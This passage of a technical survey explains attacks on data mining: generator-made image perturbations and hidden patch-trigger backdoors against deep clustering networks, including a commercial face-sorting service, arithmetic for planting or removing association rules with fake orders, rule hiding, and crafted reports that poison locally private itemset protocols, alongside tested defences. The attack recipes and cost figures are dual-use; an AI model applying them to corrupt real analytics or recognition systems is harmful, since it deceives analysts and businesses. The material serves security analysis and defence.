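After training, the analyst can freeze the network and use it to sort new images. Deep clustering therefore has a separate test phase, which k-means lacks, and an attacker can either poison the training images or alter an image that he submits to the finished network. The second attack isn't poisoning, because training has ended. It also produces no spill-over points, because the frozen network assigns each image to a cluster separately.

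### Altered inputs to a finished network

In 2022, Chhabra, Sekhari and Mohapatra, in *On the Robustness of Deep Clustering Models*, attacked finished networks. Their attacker knows the data set but not which model the analyst uses. He can submit images and see the probability of each cluster. For each image Xᵢ with probabilities Mᵢ, he looks for noise δ (here the whole change to an image) that solves

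maximise ‖Mᵢ − C(Xᵢ + δ)‖ subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where ε is now the limit on the noise. Instead of solving this for every image separately, he trains a second network, the generator, to produce the noise. A third network, the discriminator, tries to tell altered images from real ones, which pushes the generator towards changes that are hard to see.

The researchers altered every image in the test sets of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10, a further collection of photographs. They then compared the clusters with the true categories using normalised mutual information (NMI), which is 1 for a perfect match:

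| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 0.70 → 0.01 | 0.43 → 0.03 | 0.76 → 0.03 |
| MiCE | 0.73 → 0.20 | 0.45 → 0.15 | 0.56 → 0.30 |
| NNM | 0.75 → 0.30 | 0.48 → 0.18 | 0.70 → 0.22 |
| SCAN | 0.71 → 0.27 | 0.49 → 0.10 | 0.67 → 0.16 |
| SPICE | 0.85 → 0.23 | 0.57 → 0.12 | 0.87 → 0.14 |
| RUC | 0.83 → 0.26 | 0.55 → 0.23 | 0.78 → 0.25 |

Most of the altered images ended up in a few clusters. SPICE, which performed best of the models on clean images, put most of the STL-10 photographs in the cat cluster.

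This lumping does more damage than merely changing every image's cluster. In the supplement, Chhabra, Sekhari and Mohapatra (2022) give the example of four images in clusters 1, 2, 3 and 4. If an attack moves them to 4, 3, 2 and 1, each has a new number but the grouping is the same, and NMI is still 1. If all four move to cluster 1, NMI is 0. This helps to explain why SPSA, an attack designed for classifiers, did less well. With 400 queries each on CIFAR-10, the generator lowered the NMI of SPICE from 0.85 to 0.24, while SPSA only got it down to 0.64. (The two attacks measured the size of the noise differently, so the comparison isn't exact.)

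The full attacks took between 2,150 and 11,360 queries, each a batch of 256 images, so even the attack with the fewest queries required about 550,000 image evaluations. Once trained, the generator can alter new images of the same kind without further queries.

These counts may understate what the attacker needs. Training a generator normally requires access to the target network's weights, so that the gradient can be followed back through the network. SPSA estimates the gradient from outputs alone and needs two queries per image at each step. Chhabra and colleagues call their attack derivative-free but count only one query, which would normally be too little for a useful estimate. Either a real outsider would need more queries, or the generator had access that an outsider lacks.

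The altered images worked better against some other models than others. Those made for SCAN lowered the NMI of RUC on CIFAR-10 from 0.83 to 0.45, which is unsurprising because RUC is an add-on to SCAN. On the same dataset, images made for CC had almost no effect on SPICE, and vice versa.

### The test on Face++

Chhabra and colleagues also attacked Face++, a commercial service that sorts photographs by person. The service returns only group numbers, not probabilities, so they trained a CC model on a public collection of faces as a stand-in and built the generator against it. They then uploaded 280 altered photographs, ten each of 28 people. The service's NMI fell from about 0.97 to about 0.62, averaged over ten random selections of photographs. The service assigned most of the altered faces to groups belonging to just two people.

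The fall is larger than it looks, because NMI doesn't correct for chance. Sorting 280 photographs at random into 28 groups of ten would give an NMI of about 0.37, so the attack removed more than half of the service's advantage over random sorting. The researchers didn't query Face++ while preparing the images, but they did need the faces themselves, since the stand-in had trained on the same collection.

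### Defences for finished networks

RUC, in the last row of the table, is a defence that retrains a clustering network on slightly altered images so that small changes matter less. The attack generally needed more noise to mislead RUC than the other models, but RUC's scores still collapsed.

The researchers also tried to filter out the altered images with SSD, a neural network that detects unusual inputs without labels. It caught about 12% of them on CIFAR-10, 19% on CIFAR-100 and 12% on STL-10. In a separate test on MNIST digits, a simpler outlier detector based on principal components (the directions in which data vary most) caught 20%. The limit on the noise keeps the altered images close to the originals, which makes them hard to detect as outliers.

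Combining several models is a common defence for classifiers. Chhabra and colleagues argue that it is hard to apply to clustering because each model numbers its clusters differently. An analyst could avoid this problem by comparing which pairs of images each model puts together, as the distance d does, but they did not test this defence.

### A backdoor in the training images

In *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering*, from October 2026, the attacker poisons the training data by adding a small coloured patch, the trigger, at a random position in some of the images. Contrastive clustering trains the network to find what two cropped and recoloured copies of each image have in common. If the patch survives these changes, it is often the easiest thing to match. The network then comes to treat it as a meaningful feature, and the clustering step of training groups images by it.

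In the main tests, images of each category got their own trigger during training. Later, the attacker put the trigger of one category on images of another. The target was CC again, and the table shows its accuracy on unaltered images and on images with a trigger:

| Share of training images altered | ImageNet-10 | ImageNet-Dogs | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 88.9% / 86.8% | 40.5% / 16.7% | 78.7% / 9.3% |
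| 10% | 88.4% / 73.3% | 25.1% / 10.1% | 76.5% / 10.4% |
| 15% | 88.8% / 61.8% | 37.2% / 9.6% | 75.1% / 9.6% |
| 20% | 90.2% / 58.4% | 35.1% / 7.2% | 74.5% / 8.4% |

The patches alone lowered the accuracy of a network trained on clean data by at most half a percentage point. On unaltered images, the poisoned networks were mostly about as accurate as the clean network, which scored 89.5%, 36.6% and 74.8% on the three data sets. But on ImageNet-Dogs at 10%, accuracy fell to 25.1%, so an analyst with labels might have noticed something wrong.

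The lowest accuracy scores exaggerate the damage to the grouping. With ten clusters and ten categories, the best matching between them always gives an accuracy of at least 10%, so the scores below 10% on STL-10 are possible only if the researchers kept the matching from the unaltered images. Images that moved together into another category's cluster then count as errors even though they are still together. At 10% poisoning on STL-10, accuracy was 10.4%, but NMI was still 0.44, compared with 0.69 on unaltered images.

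The attacker doesn't need to know the exact model. With 10% of ImageNet-10 altered, the same method lowered the accuracy of three models, VTCC from 89.4% to 28.8%, SACC from 90.5% to 65.6% and PCLC from 90.7% to 70.9%. The attacker doesn't need to query the model, but he must be able to alter both training images and the images he later submits. The paper says he has no labels, although its main experiments used the true categories to assign the triggers. A real attacker would have to sort the images first, perhaps with his own clustering model. Poisoning just one category had less effect, with accuracy falling from 89.3% to 80.5% when the researchers put that category's trigger on images from other categories.

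A 50 × 50 pixel patch did more damage than one of 40 × 40 or 60 × 60. The researchers suggest that cropping weakens a smaller patch and that a larger one hides too much of the image. Subtler triggers, such as a faint wave pattern or a slight warping of the image, lowered accuracy by only 2.7 to 5.5 points.

On unaltered images, contrastive clustering looks more robust than HDBSCAN\*, which lost nearly all its structure when Sonic altered 1% of the digits. But the backdoor was meant to leave the clustering of unaltered images unchanged, so the test is weak evidence of how well contrastive clustering resists an attacker who wants to misplace them. According to *Sonic*, Zhang and Tang published a poisoning attack on deep k-means and similar models in 2024. Deep clustering also has its own weakness, because an attacker can train the network to respond to a pattern and exploit it months later.

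The only defence the researchers tested against the backdoor was knowledge distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another. They trained the poisoned network to match the output of a clean "teacher" network on unaltered images, using a hand-screened subset of about 10% of the data set. On ImageNet-10 images with a trigger, this raised the poisoned network's accuracy from 73.3% to 85.8%, compared with 89.0% for a clean network. However, an analyst who already has a clean teacher trained for the same task could use it instead of repairing the poisoned network.

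## How can an attacker create or remove an association rule?

An attacker can calculate in advance which changes to the data will create or remove an association rule, because support and confidence are simple ratios of counts. Attackers who target clustering usually have to search for changes that work.

### What it costs to plant a rule

Suppose a shop's data contain N baskets, of which n_A contain product A and n_AB contain both A and B. A rival who wants the shop to find the rule "A implies B" places m orders for both products. Each order adds one to N, to n_A and to n_AB. The rule reaches the minimum support t when (n_AB + m)/(N + m) is at least t, which means

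m ≥ (tN − n_AB) / (1 − t).

It reaches the minimum confidence c when (n_AB + m)/(n_A + m) is at least c, which means

m ≥ (c n_A − n_AB) / (1 − c).

The rule has to reach both thresholds, so the rival needs the larger of the two numbers, rounded up.

Suppose 400 of 10,000 baskets contain product A, 20 contain both A and B, and a rival wants to create the rule A → B. The rival needs 81 fake orders for both products to reach a minimum support of 1%, but 550 to reach a minimum confidence of 60%. Confidence requires more orders because 380 real customers bought A without B. At 60%, there must be three baskets with both products for every two with A alone, so the rule needs 570 baskets with both, and only 20 exist. A minimum confidence of 70% would require 867 fake orders, and one of 90% would require 3,400.

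The rival needs far fewer orders if few people buy A. For a new product that nobody has bought yet, 102 orders are enough, because the confidence is 100% from the first order and only the support has to grow. The rival can get nearly the same effect with an old product by making the rule more specific. If only ten customers have bought A together with a third product C, and none of them bought B, then creating the rule "A and C imply B" also takes 102 orders.

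In both formulas, the number of orders needed grows in proportion to the data. With a million baskets and the same shares, the rival would need 55,000 orders instead of 550. So planted rules, unlike bridges in single linkage, are a much greater threat to a small shop or an analysis of last week's sales than to a large archive.

An attacker who can edit stored baskets needs fewer poisoned baskets than one who can only inject new ones. He adds B to baskets that already contain A, so n_A stays at 400, and 220 altered baskets bring the confidence to 60%.

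### Why a lift filter doesn't stop the attack

An analyst might discard rules whose lift is close to 1. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 baskets contain B, so that A and B are independent before the attack and the lift is exactly 1. After 550 planted orders, the confidence is 60% and B is in 1,050 of 10,550 baskets (9.95%), so the lift rises to 6.0.

This is no accident of the numbers. The lift exceeds 1 whenever

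(n_AB + m)(N + m) > (n_A + m)(n_B + m).

If A and B were independent at the start, the left side exceeds the right by m times the number of baskets that contain neither product. If there are any such baskets, the first planted order pushes the lift above 1.

Requiring a minimum lift as well as a minimum confidence helps only if B is common. If half of all customers buy B, 200 of the 400 baskets with A also contain B, and 100 planted orders raise the confidence to 60% but the lift to only 1.19. To reach a lift of 1.5, the rival would have to place 548 orders.

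Planting one rule can also remove others. If 300 of the 400 real baskets with A contain product D, then "A implies D" has a confidence of 75%. The rival's 550 orders raise the number of baskets with A to 950, so the confidence falls to 300/950, or 32%, and the rule disappears from the results. The rival can keep this rule by adding D to at least 270 of his orders.

### What it costs to remove a rule

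An attacker can remove a rule by pushing either its support or its confidence below the threshold. Suppose that 250 of the 10,000 baskets contain A and 200 contain both A and B. The rule "A implies B" then has a support of 2% and a confidence of 80%.

To lower the confidence, the attacker places m orders that contain A but not B. The confidence becomes 200/(250 + m), which is below 60% once m exceeds 200/0.6 − 250 = 83.3, so 84 orders are enough. A razor maker could use this against a competitor's blades by placing 84 orders for the razor usually bought with them, without the blades.

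Lowering the support by adding baskets takes far more of them, because new baskets can only dilute the 200 joint purchases, not remove them. To bring the support below 1.5%, the attacker needs more than 200/0.015 = 13,333 baskets in total, so he has to add 3,334 unrelated orders. If he can edit the data, he only has to delete one of the two products from 51 of the 200 baskets.

The effect depends on which product the attacker deletes. If he removes B until only 149 of the 250 baskets with A still contain it, the confidence also falls below 60%. If he removes A, the number of baskets with A and the number with both products shrink together, so the confidence does not fall below 60% until he has altered 126 baskets.

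| Goal | New baskets | Altered baskets |
|---|---|---|
| Plant a rule: support of at least 1% | 81 | 80 |
| Plant a rule: confidence of at least 60% | 550 | 220 |
| Remove a rule: support below 1.5% | 3,334 | 51 |
| Remove a rule: confidence below 60% | 84 | 51 |

The removal that needs only 84 orders is also less thorough. Those orders contain neither B nor any third product, so they don't affect the rule "A and C imply B", and the analyst may still find the connection there. Lowering the support of {A, B} below the minimum removes every longer itemset that contains both products, because none of them can have more support than the pair.

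### Flooding the search with itemsets

An attacker can also use the same relation between an itemset and its subsets to attack the search for frequent itemsets. If the attacker plants a set of 20 products often enough to reach the minimum support, all of its 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 non-empty subsets become frequent too. With 10,000 existing baskets and a minimum support of 1%, 102 identical orders are enough, even if no real customer has bought any of the products.

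Apriori's pruning doesn't help here, since every candidate it builds from the 20 products is frequent. It makes 20 passes over the data, and in the tenth it has to count the occurrences of 184,756 candidates. Splitting the frequent itemsets into two parts in every possible way then gives about 3.5 billion rules. If the products occur only in the planted baskets, all of these rules have a confidence of 100%. A 21st product would double the number of itemsets and roughly triple the number of rules. FP-Growth, an alternative that stores the baskets in a compact tree, avoids building candidates but still has to output the million itemsets.

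An order of 20 products need not look strange. In *A Unified Framework for Protecting Sensitive Association Rules in Business Collaboration*, Oliveira and Zaïane used 88,162 receipts from a Belgian supermarket, which listed 10.3 products on average and 76 at most. They found 7,319 rules at a minimum support of 0.1% and a minimum confidence of 60%. At that minimum support, an attacker who added 89 identical orders of 20 products would make every combination of those products frequent, about a million itemsets in all.

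These figures are calculated, not measured, and how much a real program would slow down depends on its design and the computer. Al Noor (2026) describes Apriori's repeated scans as a burden on large data sets even without an attacker, especially when memory is short. An analyst who looks only for itemsets of up to three products would get 1,350 from the planted set, which would be a nuisance but would not strain the computer.

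### Rule hiding

The most thorough research on altered transactions is on rule hiding, in which a company changes some of its own transactions before sharing its data so that the recipient can't find certain rules.

Verykios, Elmagarmid and colleagues (2004), in *Association Rule Hiding*, explain the motive for hiding a rule with a story from earlier work. A supermarket gives a paper supplier access to its sales data in return for lower prices. The supplier discovers that people who buy skimmed milk also buy a rival's paper, and offers a discount on milk to anyone who buys its own paper. The rival's sales collapse, the supplier no longer has to compete, and the supermarket loses its low prices. The supermarket would have done better to hide the rule about milk and paper before sharing the data.

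Their example of how to do so has six baskets. Four contain A and C, and three of these also contain B, so "A and C imply B" has a confidence of 75%. With a minimum confidence of 70%, any of three small changes hides the rule:

- Deleting C from a basket with all three items lowers the confidence to 2/3, or 67%.
- Deleting B from that basket lowers it to 2/4, or 50%.
- Adding C to a basket that contains only A lowers it to 3/5, or 60%.

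Removing a rule without affecting the others is hard. *Disclosure Limitation of Sensitive Rules* (Atallah, Bertino and colleagues, 2000) proved that finding the least harmful set of changes is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. The proof starts from the hitting set problem, which is to find the smallest group of people that includes at least one member of every committee on a list. In the database constructed for the proof, deleting a certain basket corresponds to choosing a person. The deletion makes every unwanted itemset that involves this person infrequent, but it also makes one legitimate itemset infrequent. A method that finds the least harmful deletions would therefore also solve the hitting set problem. A longer version of the proof covers the deletion of single items.

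This result does not protect a shop against poisoning, because an attacker who doesn't care about the other rules can ignore the hard part of the problem. One subtraction was enough to find the 51 deletions in the example above.

### Lost rules and ghost rules

In *An Experimental Study of Distortion-Based Techniques for Association Rule Hiding*, Pontikakis, Tsitsonis and Verykios distinguish two side effects of hiding rules. A lost rule is a legitimate rule that disappears, and a ghost rule is one that appears only because the data was changed.

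Verykios and colleagues compared five hiding algorithms on artificial data sets of 10,000 to 100,000 transactions, in which they hid five or ten rules. One algorithm adds items, as in the third change above, until the confidence is low enough. (At one point the paper has this algorithm add A to baskets that already contain B. That would raise the confidence, so it is presumably a slip.) It lost the fewest rules but created thousands of ghost rules, because every added item forms new combinations with everything else in the basket. The other four algorithms delete items. Three of them created a few ghost rules. The fourth, which picks baskets at random and deletes the items of the hidden itemset in turn, created none, but it lost the most rules when the researchers hid ten. (As described, their count of new rules subtracts the lost rules when it should add them back, so the true numbers may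 be higher.)

An attacker can create a rule by deleting items. Suppose that 500 baskets contain B and 290 of these also contain E, so "B implies E" has a confidence of 58%. If the attacker deletes B from 51 baskets that don't contain E, the confidence rises to 290/449, or about 65%, and the rule meets a minimum confidence of 60%.

Ghost rules, which are new rules created by the deletions, seem to be rare. In *Algorithms for Balancing Privacy and Knowledge Discovery in Association Rule Mining*, Oliveira and Zaïane tested four deletion algorithms on 100,000 artificial transactions and found none. They wanted to hide ten rules, which required hiding every rule that contained one of them, 94,701 in total. But the algorithms also lost between 20.08% and 30.16% of the remaining, legitimate rules.

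In *A Unified Framework*, Oliveira and Zaïane repeated the test on four real data sets, hiding six rules each time. They chose the rules in four ways: with no items in common, at random, with high support and with low support. The table shows the share of legitimate rules lost by the algorithm that did best overall, which looks for an item that several of the rules share and deletes it:

| Data | Transactions | No shared items | Random | High support | Low support |
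|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks on a news site | 990,000 | 2.1% | 28.6% | 62.1% | 29.9% |
| Supermarket receipts | 88,162 | 1.0% | 9.2% | 66.3% | 3.1% |
| Clicks in a legwear shop | 59,602 | 21.7% | 15.4% | 28.0% | 15.4% |
| Reuters news articles | 7,774 | 45.7% | 47.0% | 67.1% | 45.0% |

The five deletion algorithms destroyed between 1.03% and 89.03% of the legitimate rules, again without creating a single ghost rule. The highest loss was on the Reuters articles, where an algorithm that picks the item to delete at random removed only about 1% of all item occurrences. These algorithms are designed to limit damage, so an attacker trying to cause it could presumably destroy at least as many rules with as few deletions.

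The losses are so high partly because the algorithms altered more baskets than necessary. The owner of the data doesn't know what minimum support the recipient will use, so in this test the algorithms broke up the sensitive itemsets in every basket that contained them. When the researchers left a quarter of those baskets unchanged, one algorithm's losses on the news site's data fell from 72.7% to 39.9%, but 17.8% of the sensitive rules could still be found.

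Pontikakis and colleagues faced the same conflict when they hid 5 of 299 rules in 5,000 artificial transactions. They lowered the confidence of the hidden rules below the threshold by a safety margin, and a wider margin caused more side effects. Their two algorithms still caused fewer side effects than one of the 2004 algorithms, because they first check how close the other rules are to the threshold and avoid changes that would move those rules across it.

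### What an outsider can use

The owner in these studies can see and alter every basket. A dishonest clerk with access to the database could use the same algorithms. So could a company that passes its own records to a shared service, though only on its own share of the data. In one of Oliveira and Zaïane's examples, several online shops send their frequent itemsets to a common recommendation system, and each first removes what it wants to keep secret. The recipient of such data doesn't know that anything is missing.

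A customer can't use the deletion algorithms, because he can't change other people's baskets, but he can imitate the effect of the algorithm that adds items. A new order for A alone changes the confidence of "A implies B" exactly as adding A to a stored basket without B does, so it takes 84 of either. The side effects differ, because an order for a single product forms no new combinations and so can't raise the confidence of any rule. It does lower the confidence of every rule that starts with A alone. If 170 of the 250 baskets with A contain D, the 84 orders lower the confidence of "A implies D" from 68% to 51%.

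*Exact Knowledge Hiding through Database Extension* (Gkoulalas-Divanis and Verykios, 2009) hides patterns by injection, leaving the existing transactions alone and adding as few artificial ones as possible. This works by dilution, so hiding the pair in the example above would take at least 3,334 new baskets, whatever they contain. Dilution also affects pairs that aren't meant to be hidden. One that occurs in 180 baskets would fall from 1.8% to 1.35% and drop below the threshold, unless at least 21 of the new baskets included it. An owner who knows all the counts can arrange this, but an outsider would have to guess which pairs are close to the threshold.

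The outsider also doesn't know n_A, n_AB or the analyst's thresholds. He can compensate by placing more orders than he expects to need, much as the owner uses a safety margin. In the removal example, placing 151 orders instead of 84 would bring the confidence below 50%. In the planting example, if A is in 600 baskets instead of 400 and both products are in 30, he needs 825 orders instead of 550.

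### Few hostile tests

Experiments that poison plain Apriori or FP-Growth are hard to find. The closest is *Robustness of collaborative recommendation based on association rule mining* (2007), which reports that a recommender built on Apriori withstood fake user profiles much better than one based on nearest neighbours. This is consistent with the formulas, because an attacker who falls short of the minimum support has no effect, whereas a single well-placed profile can become someone's nearest neighbour. *Data Poisoning Attacks to Locally Differentially Private Frequent Itemset Mining Protocols* (2024) studies hostile users, but in systems where users randomise their data before sending it.

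For ordinary baskets, simple arithmetic gives the number of baskets an attacker must add or change. Most measurements of the side effects come from data owners who were trying to keep those effects small. The formulas are exact for the baskets that reach the mining algorithm, but an attacker can't use them to predict how many of 550 planted orders a shop would cancel or filter out first.

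## Does randomising reports for privacy make itemset mining easier to poison?

A fake basket in a shop's database adds one to the count of every itemset it contains, just as a real basket does. Under local differential privacy, however, a dishonest report can count for as much as dozens of honest ones. Each user's device randomises a report before sending it, which hides the user's true data even from the company collecting the reports. The company then estimates totals from many such reports. Google has used this method to learn which homepages people set in Chrome, and Apple has used it to find popular emojis.

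### Randomised response

The simplest way to randomise reports for privacy is randomised response. Suppose an app asks 1,000 people whether they have ever shoplifted, and 200 of them have. Each phone sends the true answer with 75% probability and the opposite answer otherwise. On average, the collector receives 150 yes answers from shoplifters and 200 from everyone else. A yes proves little about the person who sent it, since most yes answers are false.

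The collector can still estimate the total. Let p be the probability that a user who has an item (here, a history of shoplifting) sends a report that counts towards it, and q the probability that a user without the item does. If n users send C such reports, the estimate is

(C − nq) / (p − q).

In the example, the collector subtracts the 250 yes answers it would expect if nobody had shoplifted, and divides the remaining 100 by 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, which gives an estimate of 200 shoplifters.

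The privacy parameter ε limits how much a report can reveal, and a smaller ε means stronger privacy. No report may be more than e^ε times as likely for one true answer as for another. In the survey, that ratio is 75/25 = 3, so ε is about 1.1.

Generalised randomised response extends the method to d items. The device sends the true item with probability p = e^ε/(e^ε + d − 1) and each other item with probability q = 1/(e^ε + d − 1). With 100 items and ε = 1, p is 2.67% and q is 0.98%, so about 97% of honest reports name the wrong item.

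### What a crafted report adds

A fake user can lie about his item and let the software randomise the lie. His report then adds one to the item's estimated count on average, like an honest one. But he can also skip the randomising and send whatever report helps him most. Such a crafted report adds one to both C and n, so the estimate rises by

(1 − q) / (p − q).

In the shoplifting survey, this is 1.5. With 100 items and ε = 1, it is 0.990/0.0169 = 58.6.

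Suppose a million users each have one item, and that 10,000 of them have A and 50,000 have B. On average, the collector receives 10,000 reports of A and 10,676 of B, because nearly all reports are random. An attacker therefore needs only 676 crafted reports to make A look as popular as B. If the collector saw the true data, the attacker would need 40,000 fake users.

*Optimizing Locally Differentially Private Protocols* (2017) introduced two methods that cope better with many items. In one of them, optimised unary encoding, each report is a row of bits, one per item. The bit for the user's own item is 1 with probability 1/2, and every other bit is 1 with probability 1/(e^ε + 1), or 26.9% for ε = 1. A crafted report adds 0.731/0.231 = 3.2 to the estimated count of each item whose bit the attacker sets to 1, and he can set as many bits as he likes.

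The other method, optimised local hashing, saves bandwidth. The device picks a random hash function, which sorts the items into a few numbered bins, and reports the function and a bin number. The report counts towards every item in that bin. A crafted report again adds 3.2 to each item's count, but the attacker must find a function that puts many of his chosen items in the same bin. In *Data Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy Protocols* (Cao, Jia and Gong, 2019), each fake user tried 1,000 functions and kept the best.

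They also derived a formula for which method limits the attacker's total gain more. For 100 items and ε = 1, the formula gives unary encoding if he promotes up to 15 items and generalised randomised response if he promotes 16 or more.

Stronger privacy gives each crafted report more weight:

| ε | Randomised response, 100 items | Unary encoding, each chosen item |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 942 | 21.0 |
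| 0.5 | 154 | 5.1 |
| 1 | 58.6 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 2.8 | 2.0 |

Cheu, Smith and Ullman explain why in *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy* (2019). Privacy requires that users with different data send nearly the same mix of reports. A large change in the data therefore causes only a small change in the reports, which the collector has to magnify to detect. In the formula, p and q move closer together, so the collector divides by a smaller number.

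### From single items to itemsets

A shopper has a set of items, and the number of possible sets is far too large for the collector to estimate the frequency of each. Wang, Li and Jha, in *Locally Differentially Private Frequent Itemset Mining*, solved this with two protocols, SVIM for finding the k most frequent items and SVSM for finding the k most frequent itemsets. Each step uses a different group of users:

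1. Each user in the first group reports one random item from their set. The collector keeps the 2k items with the highest estimates as candidates.
2. The second group reports how many of the candidates they have. The collector chooses a padding length ℓ that is large enough for 90% of users.
3. Each user in the third group takes the candidates they have, adds dummy items until there are ℓ, picks one at random and reports it. The collector multiplies the estimates by ℓ, because each item had a one in ℓ chance of being picked, and keeps the top k items. SVIM ends here.
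4. SVSM guesses how frequent each combination of these items is by multiplying their scaled frequencies. It keeps the 2k itemsets with the highest guesses.
5. Two more groups repeat steps 2 and 3 with itemsets instead of items.

An attacker with fake users in every group can directly influence every step except the fourth, which the collector carries out alone. He can still affect the fourth step indirectly, because an item that drops out in the first or third step can't be part of any candidate itemset.

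The padding length matters because multiplying by ℓ also magnifies crafted reports. Wang and colleagues showed that random picking adds some privacy of its own under generalised randomised response, so the device can randomise less. It follows from their formulas that a crafted report then adds

ℓ + (d + ℓ − 1) / (e^ε − 1)

to the count of an item. With 64 candidates and ε = 4, this is 4.2 for ℓ = 3 and 11.4 for ℓ = 10. The attacker can raise ℓ cheaply because it depends on the 10% of users with the most items. If honest users contribute 100 to the length counts, about 11 more at the high end are enough to control ℓ, whereas lowering it would take 900.

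### Choosing which items to promote

In *Data Poisoning Attacks to Locally Differentially Private Frequent Itemset Mining Protocols*, Tong, Chen and colleagues (2024) attacked these protocols and three others. Their attacker doesn't care which itemsets appear in the result, as long as as few as possible of the true top k do. He combines three operations, which he can apply to each step of a protocol:

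- **Estimating resources.** He calculates how much his fake users can add to the counts. Under generalised randomised response, each report supports one item. Under RAPPOR, an older relative of unary encoding, it can support all his targets.
- **Choosing targets.** He promotes the items just below the top k, since they need the least help.
- **Allocating reports.** He creates reports one at a time, each supporting the target that is still furthest from its goal and, where possible, other targets as well.

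For the second operation, suppose the collector wants the top five items, and the estimated counts are 50, 45, 40, 30 and 28, followed by 26, 20 and 5. To get one new item into the top five, the attacker must raise the 26 above 28, which takes just over 2. To get two in, he must raise both the 26 and the 20 above 30, which takes 4 + 10 = 14. Three would take 14 + 20 + 35 = 69. With resources of 20, he promotes two items and ignores the third.

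A fully informed attacker knows the true frequencies, for example because he runs a competing service with the same customers. A partly informed attacker estimates them from the data of users he has taken over or from randomised reports he has intercepted. Both kinds of attacker know the protocol's fixed settings, because the collector has to send them to every user.

### Results on three data sets

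Tong and colleagues used 1.8 million artificial transactions with 1,000 items, sales records from more than half a million users with 1,657 items, and clicks by about a million users on a Hungarian news site with 42,000 items. They compared their attack with four simpler ones:

- sending random reports;
- choosing random sets of items and following the protocol;
- promoting k random items from outside the top k, using the attack of Cao and colleagues;
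- promoting well-chosen items with that attack, but without planning how to divide the reports among them.

In the main tests, the collector looked for the top 32 items or itemsets at ε = 4, and the fake users made up between 0.1% and 10% of the total. At 3%, the new attack had the following effect on SVIM. The rank score gives more weight to the most frequent items and, like accuracy, is 1 for a perfect result:

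| Data | Share of true top 32 found | Rank score |
|---|---|---|
| News clicks | 0.82 → 0.23 | 0.71 → 0.06 |
| Sales | 0.97 → 0.30 | 0.95 → 0.10 |

With fewer than 1% fake users, no attack did much damage to SVIM. At 10%, the rank score was almost zero on all three data sets.

LDPMiner, an older protocol for finding frequent items, did worse, with both scores below 0.1 on all three data sets once 3% of users were fake. Tong and colleagues attribute this to RAPPOR, which lets a single report support every target. The padding length, which LDPMiner sets to 2k in its final step (64 in these tests), probably contributes too. If LDPMiner divides ε equally between its two steps, as in the original design, each crafted report adds about 100 to the count of every target.

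The new attack also seriously damaged SVSM, the itemset protocol, while the four simpler attacks failed on both real data sets. On the artificial data, the two simpler attacks based on Cao and colleagues' attack also worked well if there were enough fake users. Tong and colleagues attribute the difference to the frequencies in real data, which vary so widely that an attacker who spreads his effort badly wastes most of it.

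FIML, another protocol, gave the attacker less control. In its final step, the collector picks an item or itemset for each user and asks only whether the user has it, so a fake user can only answer yes or no and can't choose the question. The new attack had a smaller advantage over the simpler ones against FIML. FIML was also less accurate on the two real data sets, even without an attack.

An attacker with 10% of the data or intercepted reports did almost as much damage as one with full knowledge, but an attacker with only 1% chose targets less well and did less damage.

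Fake accounts are also cheap. Cao and colleagues cite a price of $0.03 to $0.50 for a phone-verified Google account, depending on the seller. At those prices, 10,000 accounts (about 1% of a million users) would cost $300 to $5,000.

### Does stronger privacy help the attacker?

Cao and colleagues proved that the attacker's gain in estimated frequency rises as ε falls, and call this a fundamental trade-off between security and privacy. But Tong and colleagues found that SVIM and LDPMiner lost a larger share of their accuracy when ε was large. With 1% fake users on the sales data, SVSM's loss of accuracy shrank from 49% to 44%, 43% and then 37% as ε rose from 0.5 to 4, but the loss in its rank score showed no clear trend.

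These results are compatible because the collector's correction magnifies the noise in honest reports as well. Under generalised randomised response, the standard deviation of an estimated count is about √(n(d − 2 + e^ε))/(e^ε − 1). Dividing the effect of m crafted reports by this gives

m √((d − 2 + e^ε) / n).

With 100 items and 1,000 crafted reports among a million, the attacker moves the estimate by 10 standard deviations at ε = 1 and by 12 at ε = 4. For unary encoding, m crafted reports among n move it by m e^(ε/2)/√n standard deviations, which grows faster with ε. So stronger privacy makes each crafted report move the estimate further, but not further relative to the noise.

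If noise has already scrambled the ranking of the top 32, an attacker can do little more damage to it. Tong and colleagues warn that a small ε doesn't guarantee good results even without an attack. Cao and colleagues found that ε hardly affected their attack on a protocol that finds the most frequent items. For a different task, *Fine-grained Poisoning Attack to Local Differential Privacy Protocols for Mean and Variance* (2022) reports an attack that works better when ε is large.

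### Defences for randomised reports

Cao and colleagues tested two defences on US census data with 102 cities as items. The attacker controlled 5% of users and promoted ten cities. The table shows how much he raised their combined frequency, where 1 means 100 percentage points:

| Method | No defence | Rescaling | Removing suspects | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalised randomised response | 2.72 | 0.43 | – | – |
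| Optimised unary encoding | 1.58 | 0.46 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Optimised local hashing | 1.18 | 0.43 | 1.18 | 0.43 |

Each person lives in only one city, so the cities' combined frequency can't exceed 1. Rescaling the estimates so that none is negative and they add up to 1 removes much of the attacker's gain. But it doesn't change the order of the estimates, so it doesn't protect a search for the top k.

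The second defence uses frequent itemset mining to find fake users. Under unary encoding, all fake users set the same ten bits to 1, and the collector removes users who share a suspiciously common combination. The attacker can evade this by having each fake user support a random subset of the ten cities, but this reduces the attack's gain. Under local hashing, fake users tend to support different subsets anyway, because the attacker rarely finds a hash function that puts all ten cities in one bin. *Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy Protocols for Trajectory Data* (2025) tried a similar filter on recorded routes and found that it weakened the attacks only slightly.

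Tong and colleagues tested four defences on the sales data, with 0.1%, 1% and 10% fake users:

- **Filtering** discards reports that support more than twice as many items as an honest report would on average. It worked better than most of the others for SVIM and SVSM. But with 1,657 items and ε = 4, an honest hashing report supports about 30 items and the limit is about 60, so the attacker has plenty of room in the first step.
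- **Randomising k** means that the collector looks for more than k itemsets, with the number chosen at random, so that the attacker misjudges which items to promote.
- **Replacing local hashing** with generalised randomised response limits each report to one item. It helped FIML in particular. However, a crafted report then adds about 32 to that item's count when there are 1,657 items, compared with 2 under hashing, so the change can help an attacker who has only a few targets.
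- **Cryptographic checks** make users prove that they randomised their reports correctly. They protected LDPMiner and FIML best, but they require a lot of computation. Tong and colleagues argue that a company willing to pay for cryptography could get more accurate results from other private methods.

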